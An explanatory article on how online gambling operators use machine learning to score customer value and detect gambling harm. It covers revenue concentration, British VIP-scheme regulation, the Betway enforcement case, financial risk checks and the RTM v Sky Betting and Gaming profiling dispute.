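# Machine learning in online gambling: targeting high-value customers and detecting harm

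## How online gambling operators earn money and score their customers

Online gambling is betting over the internet, usually through a phone app or a website. Customers bet on football and horse racing, play slots, roulette and blackjack, and pay to play bingo and poker. The companies that take the bets, called operators, kept €47.9 billion of what their European customers staked online in 2024, according to industry figures cited in Auer and Griffiths's *Differences in online gambling expenditure between players from Germany, Spain, Netherlands*.

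Every online bet goes through a named account, so an operator has a full record of what each customer did on its site. Machine learning software finds patterns in past cases and uses them to predict new ones. Operators apply it to this record to predict which customers will bring in more money, perhaps with the help of a bonus. They also use the same data to look for customers who may be harming themselves, partly because regulators in Britain, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Ontario and a few American states require them to.

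### House edge and net revenue

An operator sets its odds and game rules so that it expects to keep a small part of each stake. That part, on average, is the house edge. Suppose a customer stakes $100 a day for 30 days on bets with a 7% edge. The expected loss is:

$100 × 30 × 0.07 = $210

The customer may finish the month well ahead or lose far more than $210, but across thousands of customers who play this way, the operator can count on an average of about $210 each. A customer's expected value to the operator, before the cost of promotions, is therefore that customer's expected loss. Net revenue is what remains of customers' stakes after the operator pays winnings and the cost of promotions.

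The customer in the example does not need $3,000 in the bank, because winnings go back into new bets. Auer and Griffiths analysed 926,086 people who gambled on 15 sites in six countries in October 2025. On average, the Dutch players among them staked €1,327, deposited €241 and lost €64.

Actual margins depend on the product. The best British evidence is *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024), which uses a year of account records from seven operators. The operators kept 8.7% of the money staked on sport and racing and 4.2% of the money staked on gaming, which covers slots, casino games and bingo. Gaming still earned more per customer because people staked much more on it. Customers who only bet on sport and racing lost an average of £135 over the year, while those who only played gaming products lost £296.

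Luck can distort average results even across large groups. One American player in Auer and Griffiths' data finished the month €11.14 million ahead, enough to cut the average loss of all 361,891 American players by about €31. Last month's result is therefore a poor measure of a customer's value to the operator. About a tenth of the British customers ended the year in profit, and Forrest and McHale point out that a heavy gambler who happened to win is as important to the business as one who lost, since the operator still expects to profit from both next year. The size of a customer's stakes is also not enough to determine their value. The 1% of customers who staked the most accounted for 57.7% of all stakes but only 37.4% of revenue, so they lost less per pound staked than everyone else.

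### How few customers supply the revenue

That 37.4% came from roughly 100,000 of the 10.2 million accounts that the British sample represented. The less active half of customers supplied 0.51%. To reach the top 1%, a customer had to stake just over £70,000 in the year, which implies a typical loss in the low thousands of pounds. The median British household had £29,400 of disposable income at the time. The top 20% is a much less alarming group, because a customer could enter it by staking £1,389 over the year and some members lost only about £100.

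Estimates from elsewhere differ a good deal. Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues (*Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, 2024) found that spending was far less concentrated in a random sample of customers from Norway's state gambling company.

| Customers | What the share measures | Top 1% | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, year to June 2019 (Forrest and McHale) | Stakes minus winnings | 37.4% | 79.0% | 89.2% |
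| Norway, 2019 (Rossow and colleagues) | Net losses | 17.9% | 52.2% | not given |
| United States, October 2025 (Auer and Griffiths) | Money bet | not given | 88% | 95% |
| Great Britain, October 2025 (Auer and Griffiths) | Money bet | not given | 73% | 88% |
| Netherlands, October 2025 (Auer and Griffiths) | Money bet | not given | 61% | 79% |

The 2025 figures are the newest, but they measure money bet in one month rather than revenue over a year. Money bet is more concentrated than revenue, as the British top 1% shows, so using it raises the top customers' share, while the shorter period lowers it. Forrest and McHale cite an online casino in British Columbia where the top 20% accounted for about 80% of revenue in any single month but 91.8% over twelve, because occasional and weekly players can look the same in one month's data. The British figure of 88% for 2025 is therefore not directly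 comparable with the 89.2% for 2019, though it gives little reason to think that operators have stopped depending on their top customers.

Norway's figures are probably lower because its customers could lose no more than 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month and because most of them play lotteries. The top 10% of players accounted for 40.7% of losses in the main lottery game, compared with 78.9% in the sports betting game Oddsen. Auer and Griffiths likewise attribute the flatter Dutch distribution to that country's monthly deposit limit of €700. That is plausible, but one month of data from a few sites in each country is not enough to isolate the effect of such limits. Auer also works for neccton, a player-tracking company.

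For comparison, Forrest and McHale cite a study of 339 American companies in which the top 20% of customers accounted for 67% of sales on average. Gambling revenue is more concentrated than that. Other industries also rely on their best customers, but gambling differs in the harm that heavy use can do to them.

### How much comes from people with gambling problems

Researchers commonly measure gambling problems with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a nine-question survey about symptoms and consequences. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 27, and a total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling. The Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, found in its *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* that 2.4% of adults scored 8 or more in 2025, as did 4.0% of people who had gambled in the past year.

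Estimates of how many people have a gambling problem differ, even between surveys that use the same measure. SBC News (2026) compared two surveys that both used the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). The Health Survey for England estimated that 1% of adults had a gambling problem in 2024, while the Gambling Commission's survey of the same period estimated 2.7%. The Commission attributes much of such gaps to interviewers, since people report fewer problems to a person than on an online form.

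Estimates of how much money these people supply vary even more widely. Volberg, Williams and colleagues (2024), in a study for the state of Connecticut, classed 1.8% of adults as problem gamblers. Based on respondents' reports of their own spending, that group supplied 21.5% of revenue from all legal gambling, 21.4% from online casinos and 51.0% from sports betting. In Finland, the 2.8% with gambling problems accounted for 18.8% of spending, according to the systematic review *Gambling consumption and harm*. The highest of these estimates, 90%, comes from University of Massachusetts researchers, as reported in Connecticut Public's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024).

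Much of the gap between 18.8% and 90% comes from differences in definition. The Massachusetts figure covers land-based casinos and includes at-risk gamblers, who show some warning signs but fall short of the threshold for a problem. Including at-risk gamblers in Connecticut raises the figure from 21.5% to 70.6%. The figures also vary by product, as they do between Connecticut's lotteries (12.4%) and its sports betting. The choice of questionnaire matters too, and Volberg and colleagues used a different screen from the PGSI.

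A more serious problem is that people do not know how much they spend. Forrest and McHale report that when researchers asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost over the previous 30 days, only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure. Account records give the true amounts but don't show who has a gambling problem. In Connecticut's main survey of 5,259 adults, 1.8% is about 95 people, so a few heavy bettors could greatly change the 51.0% estimate for sports betting. Together, these estimates suggest that problem gamblers alone account for roughly a fifth to a half of revenue, though the upper end is much less certain than the lower.

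High spending and gambling harm overlap only partly. Of the Finns with gambling problems, 46% were among the top 4.2% of spenders, but only 29% of those top spenders had gambling problems. An operator that flagged only its biggest customers would miss more than half of the people with gambling problems and alarm many customers who had none.

### What an account records

Operators therefore look at much more than the total. The British records listed every sports bet with its stake and any payout. Slots customers can spin dozens of times a minute, so the operators supplied gaming data as a summary of each 15-minute period in the year. Operators also record deposits and withdrawals, payment methods, the products a customer uses, and when each session starts and ends. They keep emails and chats with customer service, and record any use of tools such as deposit limits.

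In CBS News' *Sports betting apps prod and entice fans*, a former employee of FanDuel, the largest American online betting platform, said the company could easily see whether a customer was betting within a normal range or starting to bet less. The former employee said customers who took a break would often get phone notifications meant to bring them back. FanDuel rejected any claim that it fails to act aggressively against problem gambling.

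Raw transactions are too many and too uneven to compare directly, so analysts summarise them. *Applying Data Science to Behavioural Analysis of Online Gambling* (Deng, Lesch and Clark, 2019) describes four families of measure: frequency (days with a bet), intensity (number and size of bets), variability (how much stakes vary from session to session) and trajectory (whether stakes are rising or falling). An account shows only what a customer does with one operator, so a person who looks moderate there may be losing heavily on other sites.

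### How a model turns the record into a score

An analyst builds a model using records of past customers whose outcomes are already known. For a commercial model, the outcome might be the net revenue each customer brought in over the following year. For a harm model, it might be whether the customer later chose self-exclusion, a formal request that the operator bar them from gambling for a set period. The analyst then describes each customer by the measures above, using only data from before the outcome. In training, software adjusts a formula, or a large set of yes-or-no rules, to reproduce the known outcomes as closely as it can. The operator can then run the trained model on current accounts to give each customer a score.

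A model can fit its training cases almost perfectly and still be useless on new ones, so analysts test it on past customers left out of the training data. Deng and colleagues review a study of 530 people who had closed accounts with the European betting company bwin, 176 of them because of gambling problems. The best model classified the training cases with close to 100% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to about 67% on the customers left out, the same as guessing "no gambling problem" every time.

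Accuracy is misleading when one group is much larger than the other, so researchers often prefer the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The bwin model scored 0.50 to 0.55, but its task was hard because everyone in the comparison group had also closed an account. Another team's model distinguished self-excluders from other customers with an AUROC of 0.79.

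Even a decent model produces many false positives, meaning customers it flags who are not problem gamblers. If 4% of 10,000 customers (400) are problem gamblers, a model that identifies three-quarters of them and wrongly flags a tenth of everyone else will flag 300 problem gamblers and 960 other people. A stricter threshold would reduce the number of people wrongly flagged but miss more problem gamblers.

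Operators have better data for predicting a customer's value than for detecting harm, because every account records an exact monetary outcome each month but does not record harm directly. Self-exclusion is a reasonable stand-in for harm, since around three-quarters of people who self-exclude meet the criteria for problem gambling, but many people with gambling problems never self-exclude. When bwin's site offered customers a three-question gambling screen, 2.2% of them submitted answers.

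### Behaviours that can raise both scores

A commercial score estimates what a customer will be worth. Some versions predict a particular step, such as starting to bet during matches, and others, called uplift models, predict how much an offer would change what the customer does. A harm score estimates the chance that the customer has or will develop a gambling problem. It rests on markers of harm, which are patterns in account data that correlate with gambling problems. Several of these are also what a profitable customer looks like:

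- **Frequent deposits.** Each deposit is more money to stake. Most sessions involve no more than one, and Auer and Griffiths note that several deposits within one session can indicate a gambling problem.
- **Many products.** A quarter of British customers both placed bets and played gaming products, and they supplied 55% of revenue. People with likely gambling problems also tend to play a wider range of games.
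- **Rising stakes.** Going from $100 to $200 a day at a 7% edge doubles the expected daily loss from $7 to $14. Among bwin customers, stakes that climbed in the first month predicted that the customer would later close the account.
- **Long or late sessions.** More hours mean more bets. Dutch rules tell operators to watch for play between midnight and 6 a.m., and for more than six hours of play in a day.

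Loss chasing also belongs with these, but it is harder to identify. It means betting more, or sooner, to win back money just lost, and many clinicians and researchers treat it as a defining feature of problem gambling. Yet in one study of bwin customers that Deng and colleagues discuss, people bet less in the week after a loss, while losses accumulated over months were associated with larger bets. Averages can also hide the minority who double their stakes after a bad night. A model that compares each customer's play with their own earlier play is more likely to find them.

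Operators could defend a commercial reading of customers' behaviour by appealing to revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. On that view, a customer who makes a fifth deposit at two in the morning wants to keep playing. But self-exclusion is also a choice, so the same reasoning implies that customers who self-exclude want to stop.

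## VIP schemes in Great Britain and the rules that followed

Before October 2020, British operators commonly ran VIP schemes for their highest-spending customers. These schemes give selected customers bonuses, gifts, hospitality and often a personal contact. Two-thirds of the 33 operators that answered questions for the Gambling Commission's *High value customer and VIP scheme monitoring* (2025) had run one before October 2020.

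### How the schemes worked

Operators had no common definition of a VIP. Each typically set its own spending threshold and invited customers who passed it, but heavy spending on one site might be ordinary on another. The smallest scheme in the Commission's sample had seven members and the largest had 22,000.

The personal contact was a VIP host, an employee who kept in touch with the customer and arranged rewards. Vixio, which reports on gambling regulation, describes operators taking customers at risk of harm on all-expenses-paid trips to sporting events and delivering gambling devices to them by hand. In several cases the Commission investigated, hosts worked in teams that focused on revenue and had little contact with the staff responsible for preventing gambling harm and money laundering.

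Former VIPs told the regulator that operators had used bonuses to placate them after big losses, speed up their spending, move them on to other products and bring them back after a break (Gambling Commission, *Changes to the licence conditions and codes of practice*, 2020).

Such offers tend to be profitable for the operator. Suppose a host gives £500 to a slots customer who has just lost £5,000. At the 4.2% margin that British operators kept on gaming, the operator recovers the bonus once the customer stakes about £12,000 more, which may take a far smaller deposit. The offer also arrives when the customer is most likely to chase the loss. The Gambling Commission found cases in which customers spent more because an offer reached them just after heavy losses or when their balance had run out.

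### What the regulator's figures showed

At the start of 2020, *The Guardian* used a freedom of information request to obtain a Commission report on VIPs, which gave figures for nine unnamed operators. One operator took 83% of its deposits from the 2% of customers it classed as VIPs, according to Racing Post's *Bookmakers could face ban on VIP status for big-spending customers*.

The 83% figure is an outlier and may be wrong. Regulus Partners, a consultancy to the gambling industry, called it suspect in SBC News' *Online VIP reliance exposed* (2020) because it did not match the graph that *The Guardian* printed. Without it, the operators took an average of 34% of deposits from the top 3% of customers. That is not unusual for British gambling, since the top 1% alone supplied a larger share of revenue in Forrest and McHale's data. A site that catered mainly to heavy gamblers might reach 83%,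 but that would not be typical.

Regulus also argued that the average was no more skewed than income tax, 49% of which comes from the top 5% of taxpayers. The comparison would be reassuring if the VIPs were mostly rich, but Regulus accepted that the figures could not show this. The enforcement cases suggest that operators often didn't know either.

The same report estimated that 3,760 of about 47,000 VIPs, or 8%, were problem gamblers. *The Guardian* described this as 11 times the rate among the wider public. The percentage came from a small number of VIPs who had taken a screening test, and the Commission applied it to all VIPs. Regulus objected that the public includes many people who never gamble. Among people who played online casino games the rate was 8.5%, so VIPs appeared no more likely to be problem gamblers than other regular players.

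Regulus was right about the comparison, though 8% may be too low because VIPs who admitted to a gambling problem could lose their status and rewards. Even if VIPs were no more likely than other casino players to have a gambling problem, operators were directing their most intensive marketing at a group in which about one person in 12 had one.

The report also found that seven in ten enforcement cases against online operators had involved VIPs or other very large spenders. This finding is harder to dismiss. Large losses attract complaints and police attention, which must partly explain the figure, but Regulus itself called the point fair.

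### Betway and the customer who deposited £8 million

In March 2020 the online operator Betway agreed to pay £11.6 million over its treatment of seven high-spending customers. The Gambling Commission's *Betway to pay £11.6m for failings linked to 'VIP' customers* (2020) gives the main figures, and IGA Group's *Betway to pay £11.6m for failings linked to ‘VIP’ customers* (2020) reproduces the regulator's full statement of facts.

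One of the seven, Customer B in the statement, deposited more than £8 million over four years and lost more than £4 million. Betway searched public sources at the start but could not confirm that the customer had the job they claimed. It relied instead on what the customer told a VIP manager.

Customer B then crossed 20 more of Betway's financial thresholds. Each time, the system referred the account for review and an employee declared themselves satisfied without asking for further evidence. More than two years after the first review, Betway asked for proof of where the money came from, which the customer could not provide. Betway's policy was to lock the account at that point, but it commissioned an outside report and let the customer carry on gambling in the meantime. The report did not establish the source either. Betway's board considered the case and decided to keep the customer, who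 crossed another 33 thresholds before the police contacted Betway and it closed the account.

Betway also had thresholds meant to prompt staff to talk to a customer about their gambling. Customer B crossed them 51 times, and staff made contact 12 times. In total, the account triggered at least 104 alerts. A better detection model would have made little difference, because the company already had the warnings and people with the authority to act on them chose not to.

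Another customer deposited and lost £187,000 in two days. The customer appeared to have no regular income and was gambling mostly with inherited money and earlier winnings. An outside checking firm told Betway that it had not verified the source of the funds and recommended further checks, but an employee decided these were unnecessary. After the losses, a VIP manager discussed gambling controls with the customer and left the account open because the customer said there was no problem. A relative contacted Betway with concerns, and the customer asked to self-exclude when staff got in touch again the next day.

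The Commission examined these accounts because customers had complained or other agencies had reported them, so they are not a fair sample of Betway's VIPs. But it found that the failings were systemic. Betway had no policy on contacting customers about their gambling until April 2015, and that policy had no specific provisions for VIPs until January 2017. Half of the £11.6 million was a payment in place of a fine. Betway gave up the other half as money gained through its failings, and most of that half was to go to victims of crime. Ashton v Betfair later tested whether customers can recover their own losses in court.

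### The October 2020 rules

Under pressure from the regulator, the Gambling Commission, the industry introduced its own code in 2020. The code barred operators from recruiting customers under 25 to VIP schemes and required checks before a customer could join, according to the law firm Harris Hagan. The Commission then wrote much of this into binding rules, which took effect at the end of October 2020. Its *New rules to stamp out irresponsible ‘VIP customer’ practices* (2020) called the rules the industry's last chance to avoid a ban on the schemes.

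Together with the accompanying guidance, the Gambling Commission's *High Value Customers* (2020), they work as follows:

1. Before making anyone a VIP, the operator must establish that the person can afford their spending and sustain it. It must also look for signs of harm or vulnerability, and obtain current evidence of identity, occupation and source of funds. An estimate of wealth from public sources is not enough, and the guidance advises caution about windfalls such as an inheritance.
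2. The staff who make these checks should be separate from those who manage the customer and offer bonuses. Operators should also rotate hosts where possible.
3. If the customer has previously self-excluded, a senior licence holder must approve the decision and the operator must impose deposit or spending limits.
4. A named senior executive answers for the whole scheme. Except at small operators, that person should hold a personal management licence, which the Commission can take away.
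5. The operator reviews each VIP's account at least every three months and keeps a record of its decisions. If a VIP fails a check, it suspends their status immediately until it has dealt with the risk.
6. The operator pauses bonuses while it investigates signs of harm, and considers the timing of any offer, including whether the customer has just lost heavily.

An operator may depart from the guidance if it can show that its alternative works as well. Under these rules, Customer B could not have become a VIP without proof of where the money came from. A customer who cannot or will not supply this evidence is not automatically barred from gambling, but the operator should consider the regulatory risk of keeping them.

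The Gambling Commission received 81 responses to its proposals. Its advisory group of people with experience of gambling harm wanted a complete ban. Some opponents of a ban argued that risky customers should keep their VIP status because hosts gave them closer monitoring than ordinary customers received. The Commission strongly disagreed. It did not want extra support to depend on membership of a programme designed to increase spending, and its casework had repeatedly shown that hosts lacked objectivity about their own customers.

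The rules cover personalised rewards linked to high spending or frequent play, but not general promotions that an operator offers to large numbers of customers. They also do not clearly cover a bonus that software selects for someone of modest means who has never been in a VIP scheme, which is closer to what Sky Betting and Gaming's profiling made possible.

### How far VIP numbers fell

VIP membership had already fallen by 70% when the Commission announced the rules in September 2020. By 2021 it put the fall at about 90%. The raw figures in its 2025 review are larger still:

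| | Before the rules | After the rules (2021) | 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators supplying VIP numbers | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| VIPs in total | 42,349 | 1,711 | 1,616 |
| Average per scheme | 1,925 | 95 | 90 |
| Median per scheme | 166 | 36 | 66 |

Total membership fell by 96%. One scheme with 22,000 members made up more than half of the original total, which is why the median fell by less. Some operators left the sample before the 2024 survey and others replaced them, so the last column does not cover exactly the same companies.

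VIPs supplied only 3% of revenue at the 12 operators that gave figures for 2023 to 2024. Over two years, revenue from VIPs fell from £16.5 million to £10.9 million at the eight online operators and rose from £19.2 million to £52.4 million at the four land-based casinos. The regulator counted 44 enforcement cases in 2018 and 2019 in which VIP treatment may have contributed to harm, compared with two in 2022 and 2023. Some cases take years to surface, so the second figure may grow, but delay alone is unlikely to explain a fall that large.

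The benefit to customers is much less clear. Operators reported most of these numbers themselves, and the Gambling Commission says it has no way to monitor whether VIPs are suffering harm. Customers who lose VIP status do not necessarily spend less, and in Auer and Griffiths's 2025 data, operators still relied heavily on their biggest customers.

### Rules that tie marketing to signs of harm

The Commission's next rules, customer interaction requirements that took effect in stages from September 2022, oblige operators to monitor a range of indicators of harm for every online customer. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, lists patterns of spending, time spent gambling, use of tools such as deposit limits, and account details such as multiple or changing payment methods.

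When an operator finds strong indicators of harm, it must use automated processes to quickly stop marketing to the customer and prevent them from taking up new bonuses. A member of staff must then review how the process worked in each customer's case, and the customer can contest the decision. Had these rules applied to Betway, Customer B's alerts could have stopped the bonuses without an employee's approval.

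However, each operator decides what counts as a strong indicator. Stopping marketing to a profitable customer costs money, so operators have a reason to set a high threshold. The Commission limits this by expecting a minimum number of interactions based on national rates of problem gambling. For online bookmakers, the minimum is around 4% of customers a year, according to Racing Post's *Why we should be suspicious of the Gambling Commission's plans*. That is still low for any realistic model. In the previous section's example, a model had to flag 12.6% of customers to find three-quarters of the problem gamblers.

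Compliance is also uneven. The online operator QuinnBet agreed in August 2026 to pay £609,104 for failings that included failing to notice a customer who placed about 4,800 bets in one day and 7,000 the next, according to Racing Post's *QuinnBet to pay £609,000 settlement to the Gambling Commission over regulatory failures*. The customer's bets on the second day averaged one every 12 seconds. Another customer, whose payslips showed earnings of about £2,000 a month, deposited and lost £9,000 in four days.

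Since 1 May 2025, operators have needed a customer's agreement before sending direct marketing, separately for each type of product and each channel. For example, a customer can accept emails about sports betting and refuse text messages about casino games. This rule applies whether or not a model has flagged the customer.

Since 19 January 2026, operators have also had to limit wagering requirements on bonuses to ten. A wagering requirement is the number of times a customer must stake a bonus before withdrawing any winnings from it. On a £50 slots bonus, a requirement of 50 means staking £2,500, with an expected loss of £105 at a 4.2% margin, more than twice the value of the bonus. With a requirement of ten, the customer stakes £500 and the expected loss is £21. The same rules ban promotions that require customers to gamble on more than one type of product, such as a bet on football followed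 by a session on slots. This restricts the cross-selling that former VIPs had complained about.

### Financial checks

An operator can see that a customer is depositing more, but not whether the customer has stopped paying the mortgage. The Commission has introduced one financial check to address this and approved another. Both depend on net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals).

The existing financial vulnerability check uses public information such as bankruptcy records. It began on 30 August 2024 for customers with net deposits above £500 in 30 days, and the Gambling Commission lowered the threshold to £150 on 28 February 2025.

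The new financial risk assessment uses data from credit reference agencies, which lenders consult before making a loan. The agency gives the operator an overall assessment and tells it about defaults, multiple arrears, significant arrears and debt management plans. This does not affect the customer's credit score.

| Check | Net deposits that trigger it | Lower threshold for under-25s | Position in early December 2026 |
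|---|---|---|---|
| Financial vulnerability check | £150 in 30 days | none | In force |
| Financial risk assessment, stage 1 | £5,000 in 24 hours | £2,500 in 24 hours | Approved for the largest operators, no start date |
| Financial risk assessment, final stage | £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days | Approved, no start date |

The Gambling Commission approved financial risk assessments on 7 July 2026 after a pilot. High-spending customers were two to five times as likely as other consumers to have defaulted on a debt in the previous year, according to the Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026). The Commission says that customers in financial difficulty may keep receiving offers unless operators identify them. An operator that finds financial difficulties could, for example, reduce its marketing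 to the customer or help them set a deposit limit. It must not use the information commercially.

*UKGC Sets Up Two Groups For Financial Risk Checks* (2026) reports that by mid-November the Gambling Commission had set up two groups to prepare for the checks, one on delivery and one on credit information. The Commission plans to confirm the timetable for stage 1 at the end of the year (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*).

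Even the final thresholds are high. A customer aged 25 or over could make net deposits of £2,900 every 90 days, or nearly £12,000 a year, without an assessment. The annual figure is about 40% of the median British household's disposable income in 2019. Rhodes replies that credit data is too sensitive to share at lower levels of spending, and that operators must look for harm among all their customers anyway. The first stage will also be weak, because the Commission has promised not to punish operators in the early stages for failing to act on an assessment.

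### Privacy and paperwork

More than 77% of the 12,000 people who answered a Gambling Commission survey in 2021 opposed bookmakers checking customers' finances, according to Barber in *The Gambling Commission has form when it comes to burying inconvenient evidence*. People with strong views are the most likely to answer such a survey, so the figure does not measure opinion among all customers. The Commission published only a vague summary until a freedom of information request forced it to release the results.

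The legal objection looks weaker because in July 2023 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, confirmed that the law allows lenders to share this information and gambling companies to run such checks, as long as they do so transparently and proportionately. The Gambling Commission relies on that view.

The main dispute is now over how many customers will have to provide documents. In the pilot, agencies could assess 97% of customers above the thresholds without asking for any. Since fewer than 3% of accounts would need an assessment, the Commission calculates that fewer than one in 1,000 would need an assessment that could not be done automatically. Racing Post's *racing faces catastrophic £250m hit as Gambling Commission ignores affordability warnings*, however, reports that operators in the trial warned that as many as one in five bettors who spend as little as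 £200 a year would have to provide documents.

These estimates are so far apart partly because they measure different things. The Commission counts customers for whom an agency can return a result, while the operators are worried about cases where one agency reports a problem and another does not. The Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's trade body, says such conflicts will force operators to ask for documents, according to Racing Post's *Controversial affordability checks on punters given green light by Gambling Commission*. This concern has some basis, since Harris Hagan notes that a "green" rating meant different things at different agencies in the pilot. The Commission responds that agency data is still more consistent than operators' current methods, and that differences between agencies mostly lead to missed difficulties rather than false alarms.

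Document requests are not new, either. By February 2023, one bettor in six had already faced checks, according to a survey in Racing Post's *How did we get here?*. The Commission expects the new assessments to replace many of these requests, which is plausible if operators trust the results. But it approved the policy before publishing the independent evaluation of the pilot, so outsiders could not judge for themselves. Barber's *Government washes its hands of responsibility as uncertainty over affordability checks continues* reports that James Noyes, who had called for affordability checks, resigned from a government advisory group in May 2026 over the plan to go ahead before a meaningful independent evaluation.

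### Customers moving to unlicensed sites

The industry also objects that strict rules drive heavy gamblers to sites with no British licence. Those sites do not follow the Commission's rules on VIPs, marketing or financial checks, so a customer who moves to one could be worse off.

Unlicensed operators want these customers. Two anonymous former VIP managers said in Racing Post's *'The black market sees vulnerability as commercially lucrative'* that affordability checks were pushing high-staking bettors towards unlicensed operators. One described seven firm offers and four other approaches from operators interested in customer lists, including the names of problem gamblers who had since quit.

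The authorities also take the illegal market more seriously than they used to. In 2023 the Commission's then chief executive told MPs that the risk was overstated, but in 2025 the government gave the Commission £26 million over three years to tackle it. Between January and early November 2026, more than £40 million in suspected criminal funds was put forward for freezing, according to *Gambling Commission Targets Illegal Operators' Funds* (2026).

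This evidence does not show how many customers moved because of the rules. The 2020 reform should offer a good test, since tens of thousands of people lost their VIP status in a short time. When the Gambling Commission later asked 30 operators about unintended consequences, most knew of none. Four said some customers had left, possibly for illegal sites, but did not attribute this solely to the VIP rules. These answers are mildly reassuring, but an operator can see only that a customer has stopped using their account. The customer may have stopped gambling, moved to a smaller licensed company or found an unlicensed one.

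The industry's forecasts for the new financial checks rest on a similar guess. The Betting and Gaming Council projected that 120,000 people who bet on racing could face checks and that 96,000 of them would refuse to provide documents. The forecast depends on how often operators ask for documents, which the Commission and the industry still dispute. It also doesn't show what the people who refuse would do next, and some might bet less.

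## Sky Betting and Gaming: one customer's profile and the dispute over consent

Betway's VIPs had managers who spoke to them, but most online gamblers deal only with software. The best-documented British case of software choosing whom to market to concerns a man of modest means, whom the courts call RTM to keep him anonymous. He gambled with Sky Betting and Gaming (Sky), a large online operator, from 2017 until about the start of 2019. He later sued the two companies that run it, claiming that Sky had profiled him without valid consent and sent him marketing that made him gamble and lose more.

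The lawsuit forced Sky to disclose far more about its profiling than operators usually make public. Two courts in the case also took opposite views on whether a gambling problem can invalidate a customer's consent.

### RTM's account

According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (Warby, 2026), RTM activated his account in April 2017 and at first received no direct marketing. Sky began sending it on 28 July, two days after his marketing preferences changed in its records (Warby, 2026). Sky stopped only when it suspended his account for safer-gambling reasons in late 2018 or early 2019, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428* (2026).

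Sky sent RTM at least 1,389 marketing emails in 2017 and 2018, according to The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025). That averages two a day, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025), or closer to three if every email came after 28 July 2017. The emails offered free bets and prizes, and RTM often responded by depositing money.

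The Guardian puts his losses at £46,000. However, Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* gives a similar sum for his losses over ten years, so he probably lost much less in the period covered by the claim.

RTM found out what Sky knew about him by using his legal right to a copy of his data, and later through disclosure in the lawsuit. The records filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets.

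### How Sky predicted what customers would do

Sky held about 500 data points on each customer and updated them in real time. These included the customer's favourite time of day to gamble and whether the customer was "high value". Sky built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions on its own sites.

Sky Betting and Gaming also received data from other companies. Computer Weekly's *High Court* mentions 83 data points from Signal, a marketing data company, and 19,000 from Iovation, which identifies customers' devices. Both figures come from BBC reporting in 2021, well before the trial, and do not show how much either company held on a typical customer.

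Sky's marketing team used the data points to sort customers into groups and to build propensity models, which predict how likely a customer is to do something. Decision Marketing describes three examples from the evidence:

- **Betting during matches.** One model estimated how likely a customer who bet on sport outside matches was to bet during them too. The marketing team used it to find customers who would be receptive to encouragement.
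- **Bingo side games.** Another predicted which bingo players would try the other games on offer alongside bingo.
- **Abnormally high activity.** Sky also flagged customers who were unusually active on a particular product, so that it could improve its offers to them.

An operator would want the first of these because more bets raise a customer's expected loss. If a customer who stakes £10 before kick-off places ten more £10 bets during the match, the expected loss rises by £8.70 at the 8.7% margin that British operators kept on sport and racing.

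The flag for abnormally high activity is more troubling. Sky's marketing team used it to choose who should get a better offer, although a safer-gambling team would want the same list of customers to decide whom to check on.

These models did not estimate the effect of an offer, as uplift models do. Some people who scored highly would have started betting during matches without one. The models therefore show what Sky was trying to achieve, but not how much extra gambling it caused.

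### The feedback loop

The trial judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, found that Sky's marketing involved "something of a continuous feedback loop", in a passage that Computer Weekly quotes. In simplified form, the loop works like this:

1. Sky sends a customer an offer, such as a free bet.
2. The customer opens the email, deposits money and gambles, or ignores it.
3. Sky records the response and updates the customer's data points.
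4. The marketing team uses the new data to choose the next offer and who should receive it.

Online shops target offers for shoes and books in much the same way, but a gambling customer may respond out of compulsion. Each response then makes the customer look more interested, which leads to more offers. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because the data show that the customer deposited after an email but not whether they were struggling to stop.

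Collins Rice found that this had happened to RTM. His responsiveness to the marketing was part of his gambling problem, and Sky was using details of behaviour he knew was out of control to encourage more of it. Sky argued that he must have noticed how closely the emails matched his gambling, but Collins Rice accepted his evidence that he was astounded to learn that the operation existed.

An entry for a 2017 industry award, published by DataIQ, describes another Sky system, which looked for players on an unusually unlucky run at Sky Vegas, the company's online casino. The system credited their accounts with a reward and sent them a message within two seconds of a game result. A customer who has just had a run of losses may be about to stop, or to keep betting to win the money back. Sky excluded customers at risk of problem gambling from the scheme, but it could exclude only those it had identified.

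### High value but never high risk

DataIQ's *Sky Betting & Gaming bets on data science to spot problem gamblers* reports that the company's data scientists used machine learning to find behaviour that suggested a customer needed help. Sky also had a procedure for marketing suppression, under which it would stop sending promotions to customers who crossed certain risk thresholds.

Sky's system labelled RTM a high-value customer and, when he stopped using the site, someone to "win back". It never rated him risky enough for Sky to suppress its marketing to him. Collins Rice found that Sky had set the financial triggers at levels someone with his means could not realistically reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get.

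A fixed financial threshold works worst for people with the least money. Suppose an operator stops marketing to anyone who deposits £5,000 in a month. A customer who takes home £20,000 a month reaches that threshold by gambling a quarter of their pay, while one who takes home £2,000 gets less than halfway there by gambling all of it.

The commercial label does not have this weakness, because it compares customers with one another rather than with their own incomes. In Forrest and McHale's British data, staking £1,389 over a year was enough to enter the top 20%. Sky may have defined "high value" differently, but someone on ordinary wages can easily be among an operator's more valuable customers and still fall far below a threshold designed for the very largest spenders.

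Lowering the threshold would have flagged more people like RTM, but also many customers who could afford their gambling. A better approach would combine spending with signs that do not depend on income, such as chasing losses or rapid repeat deposits. The Gambling Commission's customer interaction rules have since required operators to monitor a wider range of indicators.

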